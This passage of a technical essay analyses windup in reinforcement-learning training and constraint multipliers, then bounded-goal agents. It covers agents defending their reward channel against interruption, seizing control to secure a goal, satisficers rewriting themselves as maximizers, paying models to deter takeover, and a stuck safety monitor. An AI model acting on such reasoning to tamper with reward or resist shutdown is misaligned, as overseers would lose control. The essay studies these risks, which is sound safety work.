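For comparison, a conventional trajectory optimizer reached 32.19°. In the run without the term, the mean drifted past the limit in several parts of the flight and did not return. Williams and colleagues report one result per variant, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the gap. The last row shows that a policy can fail badly for other reasons even when its actions don't wind up.

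### Less noise, the same drift

The earlier paper *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018) addresses a different effect of clipping. The standard update treats draws of 1.1 and 3 as different actions, although the machine does the same thing in both cases. For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the same reward pushes the mean with a strength of 1.1 for the first draw and 3 for the second, and this difference is only noise.

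Fujita and Maeda replace the probability of the individual draw with the total probability of exceeding the limit. Both draws then push with a strength of 1.53, the average of the standard method's pushes over all draws above 1. They prove that the new estimate has the same average as the old one but lower variance.

Since the average push is unchanged, this method doesn't stop the mean from drifting past the limit. Some drift is useful, because with a fixed spread, a policy that should choose the limit 98 percent of the time needs a mean about 2σ above it. Fujita and Maeda consider the ability to do this an advantage of clipped bell curves. The penalty on the mean reduces that ability during training. This matters less afterwards, because the shuttle policy then uses the mean itself instead of a random draw.

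Fujita and Maeda compared the two estimates on 10 simulated control tasks, with 50 runs per setting and a million steps per run. Judging by their p-values, the new estimate significantly improved learning on seven tasks with PPO and on four with TRPO, an older algorithm that limits each policy change more strictly. In a simpler test, the new estimate had a clear advantage with batches of 5 actions but almost none with batches of 100.

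Both remedies are for policies that output continuous numbers. A language model picks each token from a fixed list, so its choices are always in range. The limit for a language model is that no token's probability can exceed 1.

### Logits that keep growing

Consider a policy that chooses between option A, which earns 1, and option B, which earns 0. Let m be the difference between their logits, so that the probability of A is p = σ(m), where σ now stands for the sigmoid. The average reward is p, and following its exact gradient gives:

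dm/dt = p(1 − p)

Starting from even odds, the solution is:

t = 2m + e^m − e^(−m)

After 1,000 time units, m is about 6.9 and the policy chooses A 99.9 percent of the time. If the rewards then swap, dm/dt becomes −p(1 − p), and the policy takes another 1,000 units to get back to even odds.

A learner trained on labelled examples behaves very differently. Suppose every example is labelled A, and training minimizes the logistic loss, −log p. Then dm/dt is 1 − p, and after 1,000 units the gap is again about 6.9. When the labels change to B, dm/dt becomes −p, which is close to −1 at first, and the learner returns to even odds in about 8 units.

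| Training time before the swap | Gap, policy gradient | Time to return to even odds | Gap, logistic loss | Time to return to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.86 | 10 | 2.18 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 4.51 | 100 | 4.57 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.89 | 1,000 | 6.90 | 7.9 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 10,000 | 9.21 | 10.2 |

Both learners store nearly the same gap, so the size of the stored value can't explain the difference. The difference comes from how they are corrected. The labelled example gives the right answer every time, so a confident mistake produces a large error. The policy has to discover the right answer by trying it, and at 99.9 percent it tries B once in a thousand draws. This differs somewhat from windup in the water tank, where a normal-sized error had to reduce an oversized sum. Here the sum is modest, but the policy rarely receives the correction that would reduce it.

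The probability is also a weak warning sign. It rises only from 99.90 to 99.99 percent between 1,000 and 10,000 units, while the time needed to reverse the choice grows tenfold.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the gap both grow and shrink faster. In large groups, a gap of 6.9 takes about 63 time units to build and about 63 to remove. With realistic group sizes, removing it can take much longer because most groups contain only A.

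Weight decay helps more. If it shrinks the gap m by 0.1 percent per time unit, m levels off at about 5.2, and the return to even odds takes about 145 units however long the earlier training lasted. A KL penalty also limits the gap. For a starting model at even odds and a penalty weight β, the gradient becomes p(1 − p)(1 − βm), so m stops growing at 1/β. With β = 0.25, m stops at 4 and the return takes less than 63 units. With β = 0.1, m can reach 10, which is far too large for a quick return.

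### Preference training and lost plasticity

Preference training often uses the logistic loss on pairs of answers. If one answer wins every comparison in the data, the loss keeps falling however large the gap between the two answers' scores becomes. Azar and colleagues showed in 2023 that when a preference is perfectly consistent, the ideal DPO policy gives the losing answer zero probability, no matter how strong the KL penalty is supposed to be. Their alternative aims for a fixed gap, so training pulls the policy back if it overshoots.

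An oversized gap from logistic training is easy to reverse if later data contain the opposite preference. But developers usually train on examples or preferences first and then apply reinforcement learning, which can be much slower to reverse it. In the two-option model, logistic training builds a gap of 6.9, which new labels could remove in 8 units, but a policy gradient needs about 1,000. This may partly explain why the checkpoint with the most supervised training did worst under GRPO in Aphale and Liu's experiments.

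A real network widens many gaps at once by enlarging shared weights, which can affect later learning on unrelated tasks. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare et al., 2024) reports a similar effect in networks trained on long sequences of tasks. The networks learned later tasks less and less well, a decline called loss of plasticity. Their weights grew over the same period, and shrinking the weights during training reduced the problem. But many of the networks' units also stopped responding to any input, so growing weights are probably only part of the cause.

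### Multipliers after a long violation

The closest match to classical windup is in training with constraints. Developers may want a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a cost, such as the rate of collisions, below a limit. The usual method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and updates λ after each batch:

λ(k+1) = max(0, λ(k) + η(cost − limit))

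With a step size η of 0.1 and a cost that stays 0.5 above the limit, λ grows by 0.05 per step and reaches 10 after 200 steps. If the policy then settles at a cost 0.05 below the limit, λ falls by only 0.005 per step and takes 2,000 steps to return to zero. For most of that time, training puts too much weight on the cost. For instance, a robot might learn to stand still because moving risks a collision.

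Strict limits make this imbalance hard to avoid. A collision rate can't be negative, so with a limit of 0.05 the rate can be at most 0.05 below the limit, but it can be much further above it. If the limit is zero, the multiplier can never fall.

During a long violation, the multiplier's growth is useful while the policy is still learning to comply, and any excess is ordinary overshoot. The growth becomes windup when further accumulation has no effect, either because the policy can't lower the cost any more or because the multiplier has reached a cap while a stored sum behind it continues to grow.

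### PID multipliers

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel recognized in 2020 that the standard update is integral control, and added proportional and derivative terms. A typical version of the resulting rule is:

λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I I + K_D d)

Here e is the cost minus the limit, I is the sum of past values of e, and d is the latest rise in the cost. *SPPID* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which this rule reduced oscillation and overshoot in the constraint violations.

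The proportional term helps because it disappears when the violation ends. With K_P = 10, K_I = 0.02 and no derivative term, after the same 200 steps of violation the proportional term contributes 5 and the integral term 2, so λ is 7. As soon as the cost falls to 0.05 below the limit, λ drops to 1.5. But the integral term shrinks slowly, so λ takes another 1,500 steps to reach zero.

### Freezing the sum at a limit

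Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, add an anti-windup rule to a PID multiplier. Their controller keeps λ between 0 and 50:

λ(k+1) = clip(λ(k) + K_P e + K_I I + K_D Δe, 0, 50)

Δe is the change in e since the last update. The anti-windup rule is conditional integration, which here freezes the stored sum I whenever adding e would push λ further past a limit. Hou and colleagues give a short proof that the stored sum can't grow during such a period, since it stays the same at each step. The proof doesn't show that the policy or the multiplier will converge.

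Freezing the sum I may not be enough in this controller. The multiplier already accumulates errors because λ(k) appears on the right-hand side of its update, and adding I at every step accumulates them a second time. With the default gains of 0.2, 0.02 and 0.05 and a violation of 0.5, λ reaches its cap of 50 after about 90 updates, when I is 45. If the violation lasts 200 updates, I stays at 45 with freezing and reaches 100 without it.

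Suppose the cost then falls to 0.05 below the limit. The proportional term lowers the multiplier λ by 0.01 per update, while the stored sum still raises it by 0.9. λ stays at its cap for about 890 more updates with freezing and about 1,990 without. In Hou and colleagues' later setting, with 1,024 steps per update, a million-step run has fewer than 1,000 updates. They also clip the stored sum once the error changes direction, which should shorten the delay and probably matters more here than freezing.

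They tested the anti-windup rule by removing it in three simulated robot tasks, with five training runs per setting. The table shows the average cost in the worst 5 percent of episodes, which is the worst one of the 20 test episodes. The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs.

| Task | With anti-windup | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Button1 | 0.414 ± 0.325 | 0.668 ± 0.165 |
| Push1 | 0.515 ± 0.454 | 0.554 ± 0.378 |
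| Hopper | 0.007 ± 0.005 | 0.008 ± 0.008 |

The worst-case cost was higher without the rule in all three tasks, but the runs varied so much that Hou and colleagues don't claim a significant effect.

In the main experiments, the multiplier was above zero in only 14 percent of logged policy updates, which suggests that it was usually stuck at its lower limit rather than its cap. The direction of the result fits this, because a multiplier stuck at its cap would make a policy too cautious, and removing anti-windup should then have lowered the cost.

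### Windup at zero

When a policy is well below its cost limit, the multiplier should be zero. But a stored sum without a lower bound keeps falling, because e is negative at every step. If the policy later exceeds the limit, it incurs no penalty until the sum rises back to zero.

The simple update at the start avoids this, because it applies the max to the stored value itself. A PID controller stores its sum separately and needs its own safeguard. Centorrino and colleagues design one for constrained optimization in general. Writing s for the stored value, their rule is:

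λ = max(0, s + k_p e)

ds/dt = k_i(λ − s)

If λ is positive, the second line becomes ds/dt = k_i k_p e, which is ordinary integration. If λ is zero, it becomes ds/dt = −k_i s, so the stored value decays towards zero and can't become negative. When a violation begins, the multiplier can respond immediately.

Centorrino and colleagues prove that the method converges to the set of optimal solutions when the cost and constraints are convex and some point strictly satisfies every inequality. Neural networks don't meet the convexity condition. The proofs don't cover derivative action for inequality constraints, which Centorrino and colleagues describe as an open problem.

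The rule does little to reduce a multiplier that has grown too large. With k_p = 1 and k_i = 0.1, the stored value rises to 10 during the 200-step violation, as before, and λ then takes 1,990 steps to reach zero. The stored value starts to decay on its own only at the very end. The rule also sets no upper limit, so the multiplier would grow forever under a constraint that no policy could satisfy.

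### Forgetting old errors

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, noticed that the integral grows very quickly when the limit is tight and the untrained policy is unsafe. They replace the sum with a weighted average:

I(k+1) = I(k) + w(e − I(k))

The average can't exceed the largest recent violation, and old errors fade at a rate set by w. The next table applies the rules to the same history: 200 steps with the cost 0.5 above the limit, then a cost 0.05 below it. The gains are chosen for illustration.

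| Rule | Multiplier at the end of the violation | Steps until it reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Integral, step size 0.1 | 10 | 2,000 |
| The same, with the stored value capped at 2 | 2 | 400 |
| Proportional and integral, K_P = 10, K_I = 0.02 | 7 | 1,500 |
| SPPID, k_p = 1, k_i = 0.1 | 10.5 | 1,990 |
| Weighted average, w = 0.05, K_I = 20 | 10 | 47 |

The weighted average recovers fastest by far, but it loses the main benefit of integral control. When the violation settles at a constant value, so does the average, and λ is then 20 times the violation. If the policy needs a multiplier of 2 to stay at its limit, this controller can supply it only with a lasting violation of up to 0.1. The heated room settled slightly cold under proportional control for the same reason. A cap has a similar drawback, since a cap of 2 is too low if compliance takes a multiplier of 3.

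In tests on two robot navigation tasks, Zhang and colleagues' method had fewer violations during training than competing methods. The full method also explores more cautiously and estimates costs differently, so the multiplier rule accounts for only part of the reduction.

A controller that adjusts the cost limit instead of the multiplier can also use anti-windup. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) start training with a strict cost limit and gradually relax it towards the real one. After each round of training, a proportional-integral controller computes a change to the limit and clips it to a fixed range. It then feeds the clipped-off part into its next update, as in back-calculation.

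When Sootla and colleagues set this feedback to zero, the controller was always saturated and did not react as violations increased. Very strong feedback prevented saturation but weakened the integral action. Engineers face the same tradeoff when they set a tracking time.

### A monitor stuck at its limit

All these rules assume that the measured cost responds to the policy's behaviour. Suppose the cost comes from a monitor that scores each action from 0 to 1, the limit on the average score is 0.1, and the multiplier uses the simple update with a step size of 0.1.

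If the monitor is stuck at 1, the error is 0.9 whatever the policy does, so λ grows by 0.09 per step and reaches 90 after 1,000 steps. The policy may not change at all, because every action carries the same penalty and the baseline cancels it. But the first small difference in scores can then have a large effect. An action that scores 0.99 instead of 1, perhaps only because of noise, gains 0.9 points of penalized reward, nearly as much as going from total failure to complete success on a task scored from 0 to 1.

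A cap on λ limits this damage unless the algorithm rescales the costs. BCPPO, for example, divides the cost advantages in each batch by their standard deviation before multiplying them by λ. With λ at its cap of 50, even tiny differences in score would count 50 times as much as the task reward.

If the monitor is stuck at 0, the error is −0.1 and the multiplier falls to zero. Training then puts no pressure on the policy to behave safely, however much harm it does. Without a lower bound, a separately stored sum falls by 0.01 per step and reaches −10 after 1,000 steps. If the developers then repair the monitor and its average score is 0.6, the sum rises by 0.05 per step, so the multiplier stays at zero for another 200 steps. With anti-windup, the multiplier starts rising at the next update.

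Developers can catch the first fault by logging the multiplier. If it climbs steadily while the score doesn't move, either the monitor has saturated or the policy can't meet the constraint. The log doesn't help with the second fault, because a safe policy also produces a multiplier of zero, so developers still need to randomly check the zero-rated actions.

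## Whether an agent with a bounded goal stops at the bound

A training algorithm learns only from differences in reward, so it stops changing a policy when every answer earns the same reward. An agent that plans instead predicts the results of its options and picks the one with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how well an outcome fits the agent's goal, and expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent picks the top option whether it leads by a half or by a billionth, so it can keep acting on differences far too small to drive training.

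A common thought experiment concerns an agent that makes paperclips. If its goal always favors more paperclips, the agent has a reason to turn everything it can reach into paperclips. The obvious remedy is a goal it can finish, such as making nine paperclips. Whether the agent would then stop depends partly on how the designers write the limit into the goal.

### Three kinds of limited goal

Let x be the number of paperclips. A bounded maximizer has a capped utility, such as min(x, 9), and picks the option with the highest expected utility. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. Stuart Armstrong's blog post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* applies this test to the expected value of x, which here must be at least 9. A homeostatic agent has a target and does worse on either side of it, as a body does when it is too hot or too cold. Its utility might be −(x − 9)².

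| Option | Expected number | Bounded maximizer's expected utility | Satisficer | Homeostatic agent's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 for certain | 9 | 9 | Accepts | 0 |
| 1,000 for certain | 1,000 | 9 | Accepts | −982,081 |
| 90% chance of 10, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 | Accepts | −9 |
| One-in-a-million chance of 10 million, otherwise none | 10 | 0.000009 | Accepts | About −100 million |

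The bounded maximizer is indifferent between 9 and 1,000 paperclips, so the cap gives it no reason to stop at 9. Only the homeostatic agent has a reason not to overproduce.

Armstrong's satisficer accepts even the last gamble, which almost always produces nothing. A commenter on the post gave the extreme example of one chance in 10^100 of making 10^101 paperclips, and suggested capping the number of paperclips before taking the average. Likewise, a cap on training rewards has to apply to each answer's score, not to the average.

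### The argument from remaining doubt

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if it has nine paperclips and 0 if it doesn't. After making and counting them, it still can't be completely certain of success, because its camera might be faulty or somebody might take a paperclip away. Counting again, building a better camera or guarding the box would each make success slightly more likely. The agent therefore continues, and may gather more and more resources, although its utility can never exceed 1.

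A homeostatic agent faces the same argument. Its goal penalizes a tenth paperclip, but not a tenth count or a higher fence.

The argument needs further effort to be free, or nearly so. In the table, each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt.

| Certainty so far | Most utility left to gain | Gain from one more check | If a check costs 0.0005 | If a check is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
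| 99% | 0.01 | 0.009 | Checks again | Checks again |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.0009 | Checks again | Checks again |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | Stops | Checks again |
| 99.9999% | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 | Stops | Checks again |

At 99.9 percent certainty, the agent can gain at most 0.001 of utility, so an action that reduces utility by more than that isn't worth taking. If further actions involve no loss, the agent never has a reason to stop. In this example, even a tiny loss per check is enough to make it stop, and lowering that loss from 0.0005 to one billionth adds only five checks.

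A penalty on effort guarantees that the agent eventually stops, but it may stop very late. If the agent's doubt after E units of effort is 1/E, and each unit carries a penalty of c, the best amount of effort is 1/√c. With a penalty of one trillionth per unit, the agent uses a million units. The penalty also has to cover everything that matters. An agent penalized for its own electricity use, but not for that of a machine it builds, can continue through the machine with little penalty.

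The premise that the agent is never certain holds for an ideal reasoner but can fail in a computer. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic can't distinguish 1 − 10^−17 from 1, so an agent that stores its probability of success in this form eventually calculates no gain from another check. This protection is fragile, because a program that stores the probability of failure instead can represent values below 10^−300 with the same arithmetic. Even an agent that calculates no gain is indifferent between stopping and continuing, unless its design favours stopping.

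Further effort can also make success less likely. Suppose an agent that is already 99.9 percent likely to reach its goal considers seizing control of its surroundings. Success would then be practically certain if the attempt worked and impossible if it failed, so the attempt is worthwhile only if it works more than 99.9 percent of the time. An agent with an unbounded goal, such as maximizing the expected number of paperclips, would accept far worse odds. It would prefer a one in 100 million chance of a billion paperclips to nine for certain, because the expected number is ten. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that a satisficer might make modest demands because a bid for power would provoke opposition.

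This caution depends on how good the agent's prospects already are. If it expects people to switch it off before it finishes, and puts its chance of success at 60 percent, any plan with better odds becomes attractive. A bound on utility therefore improves safety much less when the agent is under threat than when its prospects are secure.

### Whether a satisficer would become a maximizer

Armstrong's post argues that satisficing gives little protection in an agent that can rewrite itself. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so in general:

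E(U, if a maximizer of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

A satisficer with a complicated plan could carry it out itself, or rewrite itself as a maximizer and leave the plan to its successor. The second option is easier if rewriting itself is simple. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless very carefully written rules forbid such rewriting.

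Commenters asked why a satisficer would bother to become a maximizer, since it could make the same choices as one when it needed to. One of them answered with an example in which Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10.

As a satisficer, Sally knows she would accept the 9, because 9 meets her target. Her expected number is therefore (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below the target. A maximizer would hold out for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally can meet her target by rewriting herself as a maximizer before the toss.

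The example works only for an agent that judges options by the uncapped average. With a utility of min(x, 9), the 10 paperclips count as 9 and both strategies are worth 8.5. An agent that could commit to a whole strategy before the toss wouldn't need to rewrite itself either. Armstrong replied that such an agent would already behave like a maximizer, but another commenter pointed out that when several strategies meet the target, the satisficer can still choose among them by its original rule.

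The most basic objection is that a satisficer defined as an agent whose utility is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it already maximizes that utility. Armstrong agreed, and regarded the rest of the dispute as a matter of words. The other kind of satisficer, which isn't defined this way, tends to become a maximizer.

The inequality shows only that becoming a maximizer is one acceptable option for a satisficer that hasn't reached its target. The satisficer doesn't prefer it to other acceptable options, despite what the post's title suggests. Its choice depends on its rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first good-enough plan it finds. Designers would have to make that rule safe. A rule that favours easy plans could favour building a powerful maximizing helper, which might carry on after the satisficer had met its target.

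Requiring the agent to stay satisfied doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong considered an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold. It could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because no new information could then lower its estimate.

### Securing the reward channel

The paperclip agent knows its goal, but an agent trained by reward has to infer its goal from the rewards it receives. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that no observation can resolve the resulting ambiguity in the designers' favour.

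In one example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen is consistent with the reward being either the number on the box or whatever number is in front of the camera. The agent can test this by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward then rises to 1, as the second hypothesis predicts, and the agent learns that it can get the maximum reward without improving the world.

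The rest of the argument is similar to the argument from remaining doubt. People might take the paper away, so the agent has a reason to stop them, and more energy and equipment would make its defences more reliable. The University of Oxford's summary describes an agent that outcompetes people for energy and leaves them none for growing food.

A cap on each reward doesn't necessarily cap what an agent can gain from defences against interruption. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step until somebody interrupts it, and the chance of an interruption is one in 10,000 per step. Its expected total reward is about 10,000. If stronger defences cut the risk to one in a million, the expected total rises to about a million. If the task instead lasted at most 1,000 steps, the same defences would raise the expected total by only about 5 percent. Designers who want a bounded goal therefore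 have to limit the total as well as each reward, for example by fixing the length of the task.

Cohen and colleagues rely on six assumptions, in outline:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the signal itself.
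4. Testing the two hypotheses costs it little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen uses these assumptions to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 35 percent. The result covers a particular kind of system, which LawZero's short profile *Michael Cohen* describes as algorithms that explicitly plan over the long term with a learned model of the world.

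Critics object that training by reward needn't produce an agent whose goal is reward. A monk may realize that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and still refuse them because they would replace the monk's current goals. An agent that cares about the state of the world could likewise refuse to tamper with its reward signal. The objection applies to the assumption that the agent treats reward as information about its goal, but it doesn't show which goals training will produce instead.

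Designers may also be able to remove the incentive to tamper with the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers an agent that replaces its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. One solution is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function. If that function rewards clean floors, a future with dirty floors and a rewritten function scores badly, so the agent gains nothing from the rewrite. The agent could still tamper with the function's inputs, for example by making the camera show a clean floor when the floor is dirty.

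### Limiting the search

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to a maximizer. It starts with a set of ordinary plans, such as those a person might come up with, ranks them by expected utility, and picks one at random from the top fraction q instead of looking for the single best plan. No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original set.

Suppose one human plan in a million would be catastrophic. If that plan ranks first, a maximizer always chooses it, while a quantilizer with q = 1 percent chooses it at most one time in 10,000. The capped grader in the earlier best-of-N example limits exploits in a similar way, since with many samples it picks at random among the answers tied for the top score.

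The guarantee weakens when the agent makes many choices in a row. With q = 10 percent, six successive choices can make a particular sequence a million times as likely, which would cancel the protection in this example. Applying the rule once to complete plans avoids this, but requires a good set of plans to start from. Cohen and colleagues have concerns about some approaches to reward tampering, including quantilization.

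### Agents that care about something else

The argument from remaining doubt is about an agent with one goal and no other concerns. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, questions a similar simplification in mathematical results about power. These results are meant to support the idea that agents with widely different goals will seek power because power helps achieve nearly all of those goals.

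Thorstad separates three claims: that power may be useful for many goals, that many agents may therefore pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. The third claim is much stronger than the others, and Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because fairness, the law and other people's welfare matter too.

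Concerns such as not harming people have the same effect as a penalty on effort. Suppose achieving a goal is worth 1, and an agent is 99.9 percent certain it has achieved it. The agent can gain at most 0.001 by continuing, so if continuing would harm people, assigning a loss of just 0.002 to that harm is enough to make it stop. With an unbounded goal, the remaining gain could be enormous, and such a weak concern might not outweigh it.

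One model Thorstad examines, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, divides the universe into regions. An agent that is indifferent to a region prefers to drain its resources if they are more useful elsewhere. The model assumes that the agent loses nothing by taking resources, an assumption also made for an agent that never stops checking. Thorstad objects that theorems assuming almost nothing about designers can't show what designers will build, and that a threat with a simple technical fix isn't lasting.

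The criticism weakens the support these theorems give to predictions of catastrophe, but it doesn't show that advanced agents will have the right scruples. It also doesn't directly address the argument by Cohen and colleagues, who state their assumptions about the agent and its opponents explicitly.

### Satisfying cheap preferences

Developers could also use the bound to their advantage by satisfying an AI system's goal when this takes few resources. Suppose a model has come to pursue a high score on every task, whether or not the score changes the version of the model in use. Under one proposal, developers would give it a score of 1 after each task unless they caught it undermining their control, with a small bonus for good work.

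Cooperation is then the better choice for the model. If it is 98 percent confident that the developers will keep paying, and it would lose the payment if a takeover failed, it has no reason to attempt one with less than a 98 percent chance of success. Without the payments, it might accept much worse odds.

According to the proposal, this can't work indefinitely, because a vastly more powerful system might be almost certain of winning. It also works only for preferences the developers have identified and can satisfy. A model with a second, more ambitious goal would still have a reason to seek power, and satisfying its more easily satisfied preferences could give the ambitious goal more influence over its behaviour. The model might also put less effort into its work, or not believe the promise.

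### Language models with bounded tasks

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025, revised 2026) tested how language models handle limited goals over many steps. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each of two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, for 10 trials of 100 steps on every task. The tasks were entirely in text. At each step the model received the current numbers, replied with how much to consume or harvest, and got a reward.

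In the homeostatic tasks, the model had to keep one or two quantities close to a target of 100 while random changes pushed them up and down. It could raise a quantity by consuming more, but could lower it only by waiting. In another task, the model divided up to 10 units per step between two objectives, and each further unit of the same objective earned less, so the best strategy was to keep the totals balanced. In a fourth task, sustainability, the model harvested food that grew back more slowly if little was left.

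The project's code repository, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, gives an early summary of the results.

| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable harvesting | Partly failed | Partly failed |
| One homeostatic target | Generally succeeded | Generally succeeded |
| Two homeostatic targets | Failed, sometimes extremely | Failed |
| Two objectives with diminishing returns | Failed | Failed without a hint, mostly succeeded with one |

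The hint was one sentence saying that it is beneficial to balance the harvest across objectives. It helped considerably but didn't prevent every failure. In one GPT-4o mini trial with the hint, the model began by splitting 10 units evenly between two objectives, then shifted one unit at a time towards the second objective, and gave it all 10 units from step 6 to the end.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish the full logs and selected examples, but no overall failure rates. In the blog post *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages hide the pattern, because failures begin at different steps and can favour either objective. That is a good reason not to average the curves, but a count of failed trials would avoid the problem. Some trials succeeded to the end, and without a count, readers can't tell from the paper how common the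 failures were.

The most extreme example comes from GPT-4o mini with two homeostatic targets. From step 31, the model consumed 15 units of the second resource, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and its consumption kept rising with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units at once, and the quantity was 10,984 above its target of 100.

### Explanations for the runaway behaviour

One explanation is that the models fall back on maximization when a task becomes confusing, perhaps because reinforcement learning usually rewards more of a good thing. Another is that training adds the rewards for different objectives together. If the 10-unit task were scored this way, without diminishing returns, a split of 10 and 0 would earn the same reward as 5 and 5, so the reward would not favour an even split. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that long repetition may shift a model's internal state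 towards more erratic behaviour.

The remaining hypothesis, self-imitation, does not require the model to have a goal of maximization. A language model predicts text, and after many steps its own replies make up much of the text it is continuing. It may then extend the pattern in those replies instead of responding to the latest numbers. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* favours this hypothesis, but leaves open why the runaway behaviour appears only with several objectives.

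The logs contain some support for self-imitation, in two sequences that look like continuations of a number pattern. The runaway sequence above rises in steps of five. In another GPT-4o mini trial, the model's consumption began to fall one unit at a time, from 10 to 3, when the second quantity was more than 200 above its target. A maximizer would have no reason to count down, and a model correcting the excess should have stopped consuming at once.

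Ordinary drift could also contribute. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, estimates that each step off the usual path to a solution makes the next step 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too. Small mistakes can therefore compound even in a model capable of the whole task, which would fit the late failures in *BioBlue*.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose present their results as evidence about behaviour over long interactions and not about its causes. The results are weak evidence for the argument from remaining doubt. That argument predicts that an agent will continue past its bound because each action slightly raises its expected utility, but GPT-4o mini continued when every further unit took it further from its target and lowered its reward. The tasks also reported the exact quantities, which left no uncertainty about whether a target had been reached.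 Models with a single target generally stayed near it.

Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so their failure rates, even if known, would be weak evidence about today's systems. Researchers could help separate the explanations by removing the message history, which the models didn't strictly need for these tasks, and giving them only the current numbers. If the runaway behaviour disappeared, self-imitation would be the likely cause. Testing the argument from remaining doubt would take a different task, with an unreliable gauge and several ways to check or protect the result, each carrying a known penalty. Researchers could then see whether a model stops when the penalty for the next check exceeds what it can gain.
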